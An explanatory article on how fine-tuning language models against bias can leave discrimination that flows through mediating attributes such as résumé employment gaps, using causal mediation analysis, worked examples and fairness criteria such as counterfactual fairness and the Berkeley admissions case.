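# Why fine-tuning a language model against bias can leave bias that flows through mediating attributes

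## Protected attributes, mediating attributes and debiasing by fine-tuning

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict text. People use these models for tasks such as answering questions, summarising or scoring documents, and employers increasingly use them to screen job applicants. Their training text links social groups with particular jobs, traits and abilities, and a model that has learned those links can treat two groups of applicants differently. Developers and researchers often respond by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen to change its behaviour. Unequal treatment can arise in more than one way, and how much of it fine-tuning removes depends on the way it arises.

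Bias can also run in either direction. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, audited fourteen models with paired résumés, a method that labour economists use to detect discrimination by employers. The one model from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points in callbacks. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points. Favouring either group counts as bias here, because the decision changes with race.

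### A résumé with an employment gap

Suppose a company asks a language model to score a pile of résumés. Most of them state or imply the candidate's sex, through a first name or a pronoun. Some also show an employment gap of a year or two, and more of the women have one than the men. Women's average score could fall for two reasons. The model might score a woman lower because her résumé identifies her as a woman, or it might score her lower because of the gap, just as it would a man with the same gap.

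The example is realistic. *Reducing discrimination against job seekers with and without employment gaps*, by Kristal, Nicks and colleagues, reports that more than 70% of women in the United Kingdom who worked full-time stop paid work for six to eighteen months when they have a child. In their field experiment with 9,022 applications, résumés from mothers that showed a gap of two and a half years had a callback rate about five percentage points lower than résumés that gave the number of years in each job and no dates. Explaining the gap as time spent looking after children did not help.

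Language models have shown something similar. Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked GPT-3.5, Bard and Claude whether résumés suited a job category. Changing the names and pronouns to signal another race or sex made no significant difference. Adding a sentence about two years of maternity leave made Claude accept suitable women significantly less often, but not GPT-3.5 or Bard. An audit that varied only names would have missed this effect. Because the added sentence mentions both motherhood and time away from work, it is unclear which of the two affected Claude's answers.

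Those models are long out of date. *BiasLab* (2026) tested whether ten recent models agree that candidates with an employment gap perform as well as those without one. It used both an affirmative and a reversed wording of the claim, and on average all ten models leaned towards agreeing with it. This is mildly reassuring at best, because a model can agree with the general claim and still give an actual résumé a lower score because of a gap.

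### Mediators, proxies and confounders

In the example, sex is a protected attribute, a characteristic that a decision is not supposed to depend on. Race and disability are others. Protected attributes are usually written as A below. The law partly determines which characteristics qualify. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin in employment, and *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) takes it as a starting point. Other federal laws add to the list, and *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) includes age and disability.

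The employment gap is a mediating attribute, or mediator, written M, because the protected attribute influences it and it influences the decision. Sex influences employment gaps through childbirth and expectations about who stays at home with the children. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), which sets out a template called the standard fairness model, gives educational level and other job-related information as typical mediators.

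A proxy is a feature, such as a first name, from which a reader or a model can infer the protected attribute, whether or not the attribute caused the feature. The employment gap is also a weak proxy, because a candidate with a gap is somewhat more likely to be a woman. When a model marks down a gap, it may be responding to the missing experience or to the likelihood that the candidate is a mother, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Yu and colleagues class experience and education as job-related mediators and name and address as proxies, but they grant that the division might differ for another application.

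A confounder is associated with the protected attribute and affects the decision, but the protected attribute does not cause it. Age can be a confounder. If the women who apply happen to be older than the men, and the model scores older candidates lower, women's average score falls even though neither sex nor anything caused by sex has changed any score. A disparity that comes from a confounder is not an effect of the protected attribute, so it matters how researchers classify a feature, and they do not always agree. *Causal Fairness Analysis* gives zip code as an example of a confounder, whereas Yu and colleagues treat address as something that the protected attribute influences.

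A causal graph shows these relations together. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a set of variables joined by arrows, where each arrow stands for a direct causal effect and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. In the résumé example, one arrow runs from A (sex) directly to the decision, and a second route runs from A to M and then to the decision. Age is associated with sex but lies on neither route, and it has its own arrow to the decision. Real cases have more routes. In the paper's graph of university admissions, race affects the outcome directly and through qualifications, hobbies, address and choice of department.

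In the résumé graph, the arrow from sex to employment gaps represents an effect that arises in families and the labour market, so retraining a résumé scorer will not change it. The arrows into the decision represent the model's responses to stated sex and to employment gaps. Fine-tuning can weaken either response, but weakening one does not by itself weaken the other.

This division holds for a model that only assigns scores. In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) consider a model that generates text. An analyst gives the model a fictional applicant's sex and age and asks for a story that includes the applicant's education, employment and salary. The model produces the mediators as well as the outcome, and a stereotype can affect any of them. The analyst wants to remove the direct effects of sex on employment and salary but keep the effects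 that pass through education, which she considers acceptable. Showing that an effect passes through a mediator therefore does not settle whether it is unfair.

### Fine-tuning among the ways to correct a model

Developers train current language models in stages. Pretraining on general text produces a base model, and further training to follow instructions and human preferences produces an aligned model. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) traces these stages in OLMo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. After pretraining, OLMo 3's developers start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good responses to about 2.1 million instructions. They then use preference training, in which the model sees pairs of responses and learns to make the better one more probable. The last stage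 is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and is rewarded for good ones, here on tasks where a program can check the answer.

To reduce bias through fine-tuning, developers can write unbiased example responses, prefer the less biased of two answers, or reward neutral wording. In each case, a formula turns the model's outputs into a number, usually called the loss, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to lower it. Reinforcement learning raises a reward instead, but it also optimizes only that number.

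The literature on algorithmic fairness groups corrections by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the data before training. In-processing adds a constraint or an extra loss term to training. Post-processing leaves the model as it is and adjusts its outputs, for instance by setting a different pass mark for each group. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* that post-processing typically requires knowing each person's group at the moment of decision, whereas in-processing can work without this information once training is over.

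Fine-tuning against bias is a form of in-processing, since it changes the weights by minimizing a loss, but the boundary with pre-processing is not sharp. One common technique adds a copy of each sentence to the training data with the gendered words swapped. Gallegos and colleagues classify it as pre-processing because it alters the data. But it affects the model only through training on the altered sentences, and what the model learns depends on the loss as much as on the data.

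### Three kinds of direct fine-tuning

*Prompting Fairness* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2024) lists "direct fine-tuning of model parameters" as one family of debiasing methods, alongside changes to the prompt and to how a model picks its words. The phrase covers at least three very different methods.

One way to debias a model by fine-tuning is to train it not to state or infer the protected attribute. Gallegos and colleagues describe loss terms that push paired words such as "he" and "she" towards equal probability. They also describe adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the protected attribute from the model's internal activations while the model is trained to prevent this. A résumé scorer trained on paired words would no longer treat an unnamed nurse as a woman, but it could still mark down employment gaps because that training doesn't address them. Adversarial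 training can in principle go further. If the second network can infer sex from an employment gap, training also pushes the model to remove information about the gap from its activations.

In attribute-swap training, the developer changes only the stated attribute in a text and trains the model to give the same output for both versions. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a form of this method in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*. They build prompts about a person's work or circumstances from simple templates, and use the model's own associations to collect demographic terms. They then fine-tune the model to bring its next-word predictions closer together for prompts that differ only in the demographic term. The model should then give "nurse" similar probabilities for a young woman and a young man in a hospital, and do the same for "doctor". In the résumé example, the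 method would compare a woman's résumé with a copy that names a man and shows the same employment gap. If the model takes ten points off each for the gap, the scores agree and the loss is zero.

Parity training compares groups instead of copies. The developer fine-tunes the model until its average decisions, or its error rates, are equal for women and men, usually within some tolerance. The women's average reflects everything that lowers their scores, so the training now accounts for the employment gap, as well as age and any other confounder. But the model could equalize the averages by adding a few points to every woman's score while keeping its penalty for gaps. Women with unbroken careers would then gain from the training, while men who had stayed at home with their children would still receive the full penalty.

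### The argument in four steps

The case that fine-tuning can leave mediated bias in place runs as follows.

1. A protected attribute reaches a model's decision by several routes, some direct and some through mediators.
2. A fine-tuning loss measures the effect along only some of these routes, or measures only their sum.
3. Fine-tuning changes what the loss measures.
4. An effect along a route that the loss does not measure separately can therefore survive fine-tuning.

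Premise 1 is an empirical claim about models, and Yu and colleagues designed their data to test it. They built 60,800 résumés from US population statistics, so that education, experience, names and addresses vary with sex and race roughly as they do in the population, and then split the effect on a model's scores by route. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) is also relevant to this premise. Premise 2 can mostly be checked by reading the formula. Lan and colleagues' loss is a convenient example because their prompts hold everything fixed except the demographic term.

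The argument's weak point is a seldom-stated assumption that it needs alongside premise 3, that training leaves much of what the loss does not measure roughly unchanged. This assumption can fail because a network uses the same weights for many different inputs, so training that changes one response can also change others. Lan and colleagues test for one kind of spillover by training on gender and race and then measuring bias on religion and nationality. Gadhia and colleagues compare the same model after each training stage, both when a prompt states a person's gender and when the model has to supply it. Step 4 concludes only that a mediated effect *can* survive. Experiments are needed to find out how often it does, and how much of it remains.

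Some of those experiments examine the model's internals. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, measure bias in both a model's internal representation of a user's competence and its visible answers. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* is another example. Evidence from a model's internals concerns encoded bias (group associations in its activations) rather than expressed bias (bias in its outputs). It supports step 4 less directly than a test on decisions would, because an association can exist in the activations without affecting any applicant, while a penalty for employment gaps lowers a score every time the model applies it.

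## Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

Women's and men's average scores can show that the two groups differ, but not how much of the difference comes from stated sex and how much from employment gaps. The usual definitions for separating these effects come from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), which first appeared in 2001. These definitions compare counterfactuals, which here are the scores candidates would get if some fact about them were different.

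Let A = 1 for a woman and A = 0 for a man. Let M = 1 for a résumé with an employment gap and M = 0 for one without, and let Y be the score. Y(1) is the score a candidate would get as a woman, and M(1) is the work history the candidate would have as a woman. Y(1, 0) is the score the candidate would get as a woman if the résumé were edited to show no gap. The notation can be nested, so Y(1, M(0)) is the score a candidate would get as a woman with the work history the same candidate would have had as a man. E[ ] is the average over all candidates.

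Suppose that 20% of the men and 60% of the women have a gap, and that sex is the only reason for the difference. The scorer follows a simple formula:

Y = 70 − 4A − 10M

Every candidate starts at 70, a woman loses 4 points, and anyone with a gap loses 10.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The total effect is the change in the average score when candidates change from men to women and their work histories change too:

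total effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Men average 70 − (10 × 0.2) = 68. Women average 70 − 4 − (10 × 0.6) = 60. The total effect is −8.

The controlled direct effect holds the gap at one chosen value, m, for everybody:

controlled direct effect = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]

This is the average score as women minus the average score as men when either every résumé shows a gap or none does. The scores are 66 as women and 70 as men without a gap, and 56 and 60 with one, so the effect is −4 in both cases.

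The natural direct effect lets work histories vary from one candidate to the next, but each candidate keeps the history that he or she would have as a man:

natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)]

Now 20% of candidates have a gap on both sides of the comparison, and only the sex that the scorer responds to differs. The averages are 70 − 4 − (10 × 0.2) = 64 and 68, so the effect is again −4. Pearl connects this definition with discrimination law by citing a US appeals court, which held in 1996 that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race, age or sex had been different and everything else had been the same.

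For the natural indirect effect, the scorer treats every candidate as a man, but the candidates have the work histories they would have as women:

natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0)]

The share with a gap rises from 20% to 60%, which lowers the average from 68 to 70 − (10 × 0.6) = 64, so the indirect effect is −4. It has no controlled version, because fixing the gap at some value would not stop the scorer from responding to sex. In Pearl's practical reading, the indirect effect is the disparity that would remain if a law stopped employers from asking about sex and nothing else revealed it. Whether that disparity would be wrongful is a separate question.

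The direct effect of −4 and the indirect effect of −4 add up to the total of −8, but they affect candidates differently. Every woman loses four points for her sex. The indirect effect is an average of some large losses and many zeros. If no candidate would have a gap as a man but not as a woman, 40% of candidates would lose ten points through the gap and the rest would lose nothing.

Direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs and partly or fully cancel. Yu and colleagues found effects that cancelled in 6 of the 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute that they tested. When Mistral-7B scored applicants for construction work, the total effect of being male was 0.24 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. This was the sum of a direct effect of −2.43 and an indirect effect of 2.67, both of which an audit of average scores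 would have missed.

### Mediation and moderation

Mediation means that A changes M, while moderation means that A changes how much M affects the outcome. In the example so far, sex changes how many candidates have a gap, but a gap lowers the score by ten points for men and women alike, so there is mediation without moderation.

Suppose instead that the scorer takes off five more points when a woman has a gap, as it might if it took a woman's gap for motherhood and a man's for a sabbatical:

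Y = 70 − 4A − 10M − 5AM

The last term is zero unless the candidate is a woman and has a gap.

| Effect on the average score | Same penalty for everyone | Five extra points off for women |
|---|---|---|
| Total | −8 | −11 |
| Controlled direct, no gap | −4 | −4 |
| Controlled direct, gap | −4 | −9 |
| Natural direct | −4 | −5 |
| Natural indirect | −4 | −4 |

The controlled direct effect now depends on whether the résumés show a gap. The natural direct effect is the average of the two controlled effects, weighted by the shares of men without a gap (80%) and with one (20%).

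The natural direct and indirect effects add up to −9, but the total effect is −11. The missing −2 is −5 × 0.4, the extra penalty applied to gaps that the candidates would not have had as men. Neither natural effect includes it, because the direct effect uses men's gaps and the indirect effect uses men's penalty. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the natural direct effect of changing men into women minus the natural indirect effect of changing women back into men. In a linear model, where sex does not alter the penalty for a gap, the total is the sum of the natural direct and indirect effects.

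Other researchers include the remainder in the indirect effect, which they define as the total effect minus the direct effect. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019) use this definition in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, as do Yu and colleagues. It makes the indirect effect here −6 instead of −4. Both figures are correct under their own definitions, but two auditors of the same scorer could publish different numbers for what they both call the natural indirect effect.

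The remainder can be the whole effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when he receives a certain treatment, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. The treatment has no natural direct effect on him, because without it he would take no aspirin. Similarly, suppose that only women have gaps in their résumés and that a scorer penalises gaps only in women. Relabelling the men as women changes no scores, since none of the men has a gap. Giving the men gaps changes no scores either, since the scorer ignores gaps in men. The natural direct and indirect effects are both zero, but women score lower on average. An auditor would find the penalty only by starting from women's résumés and relabelling them as men's.

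Moderation can also occur without mediation. If 40% of men and 40% of women had a gap, there would be no indirect effect, but the extra five points would still lower women's average by two points.

### Path-specific effects

Real résumés contain several mediators, and one can affect another. For example, an employment gap may keep a candidate from being promoted and leave her with a less senior job. Sex can then affect the score directly, through the gap alone, through seniority alone, or through the gap and then seniority.

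A path-specific effect is the part of the total effect that travels along chosen routes. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) defines it by blocking arrows in the causal graph. Each variable responds along the chosen routes as if A had changed from 0 to 1, but across a blocked arrow as if A were still 0. The path-specific effect is the total effect in this altered graph. Leaving only the arrow from A to the decision open gives the natural direct effect, and blocking only that arrow gives the natural indirect effect.

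With L for seniority, the effect along every route that avoids the gap is, in the notation of Nabi and colleagues:

E[Y(1, M(0), L(1, M(0)))] − E[Y(0)]

The first term is the average score candidates would get if they were women but had the gaps they would have had as men, and the seniority that women with those gaps would reach. The second term is the average score they would get as men.

Suppose that, of the ten points a linear scorer deducts for a gap, six are for the gap itself and four are for the less senior job that follows from it. The effect through the gap alone is 0.4 × −6 = −2.4, and the effect through the gap and then seniority is 0.4 × −4 = −1.6. They add up to the indirect effect of −4.

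Outside linear models, a researcher may be unable to make this split. To isolate the route through the gap and then seniority, the researcher must give the gap the value it would have for a woman when it affects seniority, and the value it would have for a man when it affects the score directly. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, and they prove that no experiment on the variables in the graph can determine the effect. In their example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia and headaches. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics taken for it, so researchers cannot work out AZT's effect with the antibiotics' contribution removed. Researchers can remove the painkillers' contribution, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

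Yu and colleagues separate the effects that pass through qualifications from those that pass through proxies. Because either group of variables might influence the other, they calculate each effect in both possible orders and average the results. When Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite scored accountants, being male raised the average score by 1.08 points. The direct effect was 5.25 points and the indirect effect was −4.18, made up of −6.21 through proxies and 2.03 through qualifications.

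None of these résumés stated the candidate's sex, so a direct effect of 5.25 is surprising. Yu and colleagues found direct effects in 49 of the 80 cases in which the résumé neither stated the protected attribute nor showed a photograph. They conclude that the models inferred the attribute from details such as names. They may well be right, but an effect is direct only relative to the mediators measured, and the measurements here were coarse. The analysis of sex, for example, classed each first name as typically male, typically female or neutral. If a model responded differently to two names in the same class, the analysis could count the difference as direct even though it came through the name.

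### Three routes through a language model

A language model that rates a candidate lower because of an employment gap may be responding to the missing experience or to an inference that the candidate is a mother. Both are indirect effects under the definitions above, because the text differs only in the gap.

A model can also infer in the other direction, from stated sex to an unstated attribute. If a résumé identifies the candidate as a woman, the model might infer that she is less competent than a man with an otherwise identical résumé, without any evidence for this in the text. This is a direct effect, because the two résumés differ only in stated sex. Inside the network, however, the effect passes through a mediator, the model's estimate of her competence.

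Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, offer some evidence on whether models respond to a feature itself or to what they infer from it. They sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary or legal advice, and signalled the user's race through a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a plain statement. They also asked each model to guess the user's race. The guess significantly predicted the advice in seven of the nine combinations of model and task, and in those seven it mattered more than the signalled race. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, the guessed race was associated with a difference of $1,239, and the signalled race with a difference of $238.

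But inferences about race cannot easily explain all the results. OLMo-2 never labeled a user writing in African American Vernacular English as Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models, from 8% below parity to 8% above it depending on the task. The simplest explanation is that it responded to the wording, though its answers about race may not reflect everything it inferred.

A researcher could add the same gap to a résumé that clearly belongs to a man. The penalty should shrink or vanish if it comes from a guess that the candidate is a mother, but stay the same if it comes from the missing experience. A smaller penalty would still be ambiguous, because the model might count gaps less heavily for men, which would be moderation.

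Fuentes and Mueller provide evidence that models infer competence from a stated attribute. Changing only the user's stated group shifted the models' internal estimate of the user's expertise, and artificially changing that estimate altered hiring decisions. However, hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups, so this path from group to decision can exist without producing a measurable disparity.

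When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning adds mediators that anyone can read. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared a model's reasoning about the same résumés when they were attributed to Black women and to white men, and sorted the sentences into 16 clusters. Across eight résumés, the presence or absence of sentences from these clusters accounted for an average of 77.5% of the effect of race and sex on the decision. The mediation was statistically significant for five résumés. This estimate comes from a regression, and it would be too high if an existing leaning towards one decision produced both the sentences and the answer.

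### Estimating the effects for people

The same kind of problem is much harder to avoid in data about people. A company's records show each candidate with one sex, one work history and one decision. Nobody's record contains Y(1, M(0)), the score of a woman with the work history she would have had as a man. Pearl shows how to calculate its average from ordinary data under certain assumptions. In the simplest case, the natural direct effect is:

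Σₘ (E[Y | A=1, M=m] − E[Y | A=0, M=m]) × P(M=m | A=0)

The formula takes the difference between women's and men's average scores, first among candidates without a gap and then among those with one, and averages the two differences, weighted by how common each kind of history is among men. In the original example, this gives (−4 × 0.8) + (−4 × 0.2) = −4.

The natural indirect effect is:

Σₘ E[Y | A=0, M=m] × (P(M=m | A=1) − P(M=m | A=0))

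To get the indirect effect, we multiply men's average score for each history (70 without a gap, 60 with one) by the share of women with that history minus the share of men, then add the two products: 70 × (0.4 − 0.8) + 60 × (0.6 − 0.2) = −28 + 24 = −4.

These calculations are valid only if there is no unmeasured confounding, meaning that no unmeasured variable affects both sex and the score, both sex and the gap, or both the gap and the score. If researchers have measured a confounder such as age, they can do the calculation among candidates of the same age and then average the results. Confounding between the gap and the score is usually the biggest problem. For instance, poor health can cause both a gap and a weaker application. If the data do not record health, the estimated penalty for a gap will include some of the penalty for illness.

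Measuring the confounder is not always enough. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) states that a confounder of the mediator and the outcome must not be an effect of the treatment, which here is sex. Part-time work could break this rule, because sex influences who works part-time, and part-time work might both make a later gap more likely and lower the score directly. It would then be a recanting witness, like pneumonia in the AZT example.

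*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the natural direct effect to a 1992 paper by Robins and Greenland, who called it the "pure" direct effect, and notes that Pearl needed stronger independence assumptions to calculate it. One is that, given the measured confounders, a candidate's score as a woman with a given work history is independent of the work history that candidate would have had as a man. No experiment can check this assumption, because nobody can observe both in the same person. In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) develop an alternative that splits the treatment into separable components and defines direct effects by intervening on them. This approach suits résumés, because a researcher can change the name and the work history independently.

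The causal graph must be correct as well, and data alone often cannot show whether it is. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, when the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 34% of female applicants. Within departments, the rates were about the same. The ten-point difference is mostly an indirect effect if sex influenced which department people applied to, but if department were a confounder, the same figures would show almost no effect of sex. Binkyte and colleagues also warn about how data are collected, using a hypothetical example in which the records come mainly from labour unions, and both political belief and being hired affect who joins. Belief and hiring would then be associated in the data even if neither influenced the other.

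### Editing a prompt and changing a person

A researcher can ask a language model about the same candidate twice, making any change to the text the second time. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) contrast this with medicine, where nobody can observe how a patient who took one drug would have done on another. They gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the words "The nurse said that" and found that "he" was 0.14 times as likely as "she" to come next. With "man" in place of "nurse", "he" was 13.1 times as likely as "she". Both numbers come directly from the model, so neither has to be estimated.

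For a résumé scorer, Y(1, M(0)) is the score given to a résumé with a woman's name and a man's work history. A researcher can write that résumé and have the model score it. If the score varies from run to run, the researcher can repeat the test enough times to estimate the average as precisely as needed. Unmeasured confounding is not a concern, because the researcher controls every word.

The measurement gives the exact effect of the edit, but the edit may change more than the attribute. In an example from *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an editor cannot add or remove "Mr." without also changing the pronouns, so the effect of the title alone cannot be measured. Names can signal social class as well as race. Tonneau and colleagues found that in eight of their nine combinations of model and task, at least two ways of signalling race gave significantly different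 results in opposite directions. An audit that uses only names measures the effect of those names, and another signal of race might give a different result.

For most purposes, it is impossible even in principle to change a person's race or sex and see what that person would then have written. Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Some Reflections on Drawing Causal Inference using Textual Data*, consider a study of Reddit posts in which an author's gender might affect a post's tone, style and topic as well as the label next to it. They call it "highly speculative" to ask what the author would have written as someone of another gender. Race and sex come before almost everything else in a person's life, so it is unclear what the comparison should hold fixed. They recommend studying the reader's perception instead, since an experimenter can change the label without changing the post. *Causal Effects of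 Linguistic Properties* (2020) similarly distinguishes the property a writer intends a text to have from the property a reader perceives.

The two factors in the indirect effect, −10 × 0.4, therefore rest on different kinds of evidence. The −10 is the scorer's response to a gap, which a researcher can measure by editing résumés. The 0.4 is the difference between the shares of women and men who have a gap. A survey can measure that difference, but attributing it to sex requires the assumptions about confounding and the causal graph.

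Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, shows how a study can avoid that last step. Leavitt defines the effect as the difference between a decision-maker's responses to two files, and the researcher chooses which features of the files differ along with race. The researcher can hold everything else equal, or let features such as neighbourhood and criminal record differ as they typically do between the groups. For the résumé scorer, the first comparison gives −4. The second gives −8 if the files reflect women's and men's actual gap rates. This −8 is the effect of giving the scorer one kind of file instead of the other, whatever caused the gaps.

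Leavitt responds to critics such as Kohler-Hausmann, who argued in 2019 that race cannot be an isolated treatment in a counterfactual model and that discrimination is therefore not the "treatment effect of race". On this view, traits such as neighbourhood are part of what a racial category is, so a comparison that equalizes them is no longer about race. Leavitt accepts much of this account of race but denies that a causal effect requires all else to be equal. The choice of comparison can change a study's conclusion. In a reanalysis of an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning, Hispanic voters favoured a Hispanic candidate when the candidates' other traits varied with ethnicity, but showed no detectable preference when those traits were equal.

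## When an effect through a mediator counts as bias

Suppose fine-tuning removes a résumé scorer's response to stated sex but leaves its ten-point penalty for an employment gap. Women still average four points less than men because they have gaps more often. This difference is a failure of the fine-tuning only if the penalty is objectionable. Few people would object if a warehouse asked forklift drivers for a licence, even if fewer women than men hold one, but many would object if it marked down applicants from mostly Black neighbourhoods. The two cases have the same causal graph, in which a protected attribute influences a mediator and the mediator influences the decision, so the graph can't be used to decide which penalties are objectionable.

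Researchers have proposed several criteria for deciding when an effect through a mediator counts as bias. The criteria differ on which routes are acceptable by default and who decides on the exceptions.

### Counterfactual fairness

The strictest criterion comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. With X for everything observed about a candidate apart from the protected attribute, a decision Y is counterfactually fair if

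P(Y(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Y(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every decision y and every other value a′ of the attribute. Both sides describe the same candidate, who actually has attribute a and features x. On the right-hand side the attribute changes and so does everything it influences, while causes that it does not influence stay as they were. The criterion therefore rules out direct and indirect effects alike. It also applies to each kind of candidate separately. Kusner and colleagues reject a version based on averages, because a model could satisfy it while strongly favouring half the candidates and strongly disfavouring the other half.

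The simplest way to satisfy the criterion is to use only features that the attribute does not influence. A scorer can also use a mediator if it removes the attribute's influence on that mediator. Suppose that being a woman adds exactly eight months to the time any candidate spends out of work. A scorer that subtracts eight months from every woman's total before applying its penalty gives each candidate the same score they would have received had their sex been different. But this scorer needs the candidate's sex as an input, and it fails an attribute-swap test because a twelve-month gap lowers the score less on a résumé with a woman's name. Attribute-swap training would therefore push it away from counterfactual fairness.

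Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that counterfactual fairness is close to demographic parity, a much simpler criterion that requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. According to the paper, any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and a trivial change makes an algorithm that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair.

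Parity, meaning equal average scores for men and women, does not guarantee counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's score would be the same if their sex were different. Suppose a scorer ignores sex but deducts ten points for a gap, and adding four points to every woman's score equalizes the averages. A woman who would also have had a gap as a man then scores four points more than she would have as a man. Confounders can also make a scorer meet one criterion but not the other. A scorer that used only age would be counterfactually fair to women, because sex does not change age, but it could violate parity if the women were older than the men.

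### Resolving variables, proxies and chosen paths

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, allow some indirect effects. They call a variable resolving if the protected attribute A influences it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a path of arrows leads from A to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. They call this the skeptic's viewpoint, in which every path is suspect until someone justifies a variable along it.

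Their "benevolent" viewpoint reverses the default. Every route is acceptable unless it passes through a feature that someone has labelled a proxy, such as a name or the language a person speaks at home. A decision shows no proxy discrimination based on a proxy P if

P(Y | do(P = p)) = P(Y | do(P = p′))

for all values p and p′. Here do(P = p) means setting the proxy to p by intervention and letting anything it influences change as well. Kilbertus and colleagues focus on proxies partly because nobody can assign race or sex at random, whereas an experimenter can easily change a name. An attribute swap that changes only the name on a résumé is a direct test for proxy discrimination based on names.

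Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, set no default for whether an effect through a mediator counts as bias. They define discrimination as an effect of the attribute along particular paths that people consider unacceptable in that setting, and they require this effect to lie between two bounds, in practice usually both zero. In their example, sex affects a construction agency's hiring decisions directly and through two mediators, the applicant's number of children and a test of physical strength. They would forbid the direct effect and the path through children but allow the path through the test. For accountants, the path through a fitness test would be unacceptable too. Nabi and colleagues add that choosing the paths requires input from policymakers, legal experts or the general public.

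Labelling variables and choosing paths can give different answers about whether an effect counts as bias. Suppose that looking after children leaves women less time to train for the strength test. If the test is labelled a resolving variable, it blocks this path and the effect is acceptable. Under Nabi and Shpitser's criterion, someone has to judge separately whether the path through children and then the test is acceptable.

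Their criterion also has a weakness, because it constrains an average. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* that the natural direct effect can be zero even if one university department favours men and another favours women.

### Berkeley, a licence and an address

The table applies each criterion to an effect through a single mediator. It assumes that the job requires a licence and that an address is irrelevant to the job.

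| Criterion | Department choice at Berkeley | Licence | Home address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| No unresolved discrimination | Allowed if department choice is resolving | Allowed | Forbidden |
| No proxy discrimination | Allowed unless department is a proxy | Allowed | Forbidden if address is a proxy |
| No effect along chosen paths | Depends on the paths chosen | Allowed | Forbidden |

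At Berkeley, men's admission rate was ten points higher than women's because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. In the six largest departments, 45% of men and 30% of women got in. If the men had applied where the women did, and each department had admitted men at the same rate as before, about 30% of them would have got in. If the women had applied where the men did, with women's admission rates, about 52% would have got in. The average direct effect is therefore close to zero when departments are weighted by women's applications, and about seven points in women's favour when they are weighted by men's. The two results differ mainly because one department admitted 82% of its 108 female applicants and 62% of its 825 male applicants.

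Under counterfactual fairness, the overall gap is unfair, and Bhadane and colleagues prove that in this case the criterion implies equal admission rates for men and women. Kusner and colleagues, however, consider women's higher rejection rate acceptable if the choice of course was under the applicant's control, and they offer a path-dependent version of their criterion that holds such mediators at their actual values. Kilbertus and colleagues reach a similar result by treating department choice as a resolving variable.

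A year later, the four researchers who had proposed counterfactual fairness put more weight on what lay behind applicants' choices. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) argue that one can still judge the outcome unfair on those grounds. Applicants had some say over where they applied, but none over the gender norms they grew up with or the scarcity of role models. The original 1975 study had made a similar point. It cleared the admissions committees but concluded that socialization and education had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields.

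It also matters who influenced the mediator. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) raises the possibility that a department advertised its programme in a way that discouraged women from applying. The university would then be partly responsible for the mediator, so pointing to women's choices would be a poor defence.

*Fair Enough?* (2023) concludes from the causal structure that Berkeley's departments did not directly discriminate by sex. This conclusion depends on the assumption that nothing unmeasured affected both department choice and admission, which the statistician William Kruskal challenged in the 1970s. For example, if the women who applied to a department were better qualified than the men, equal admission rates would hide discrimination against women.

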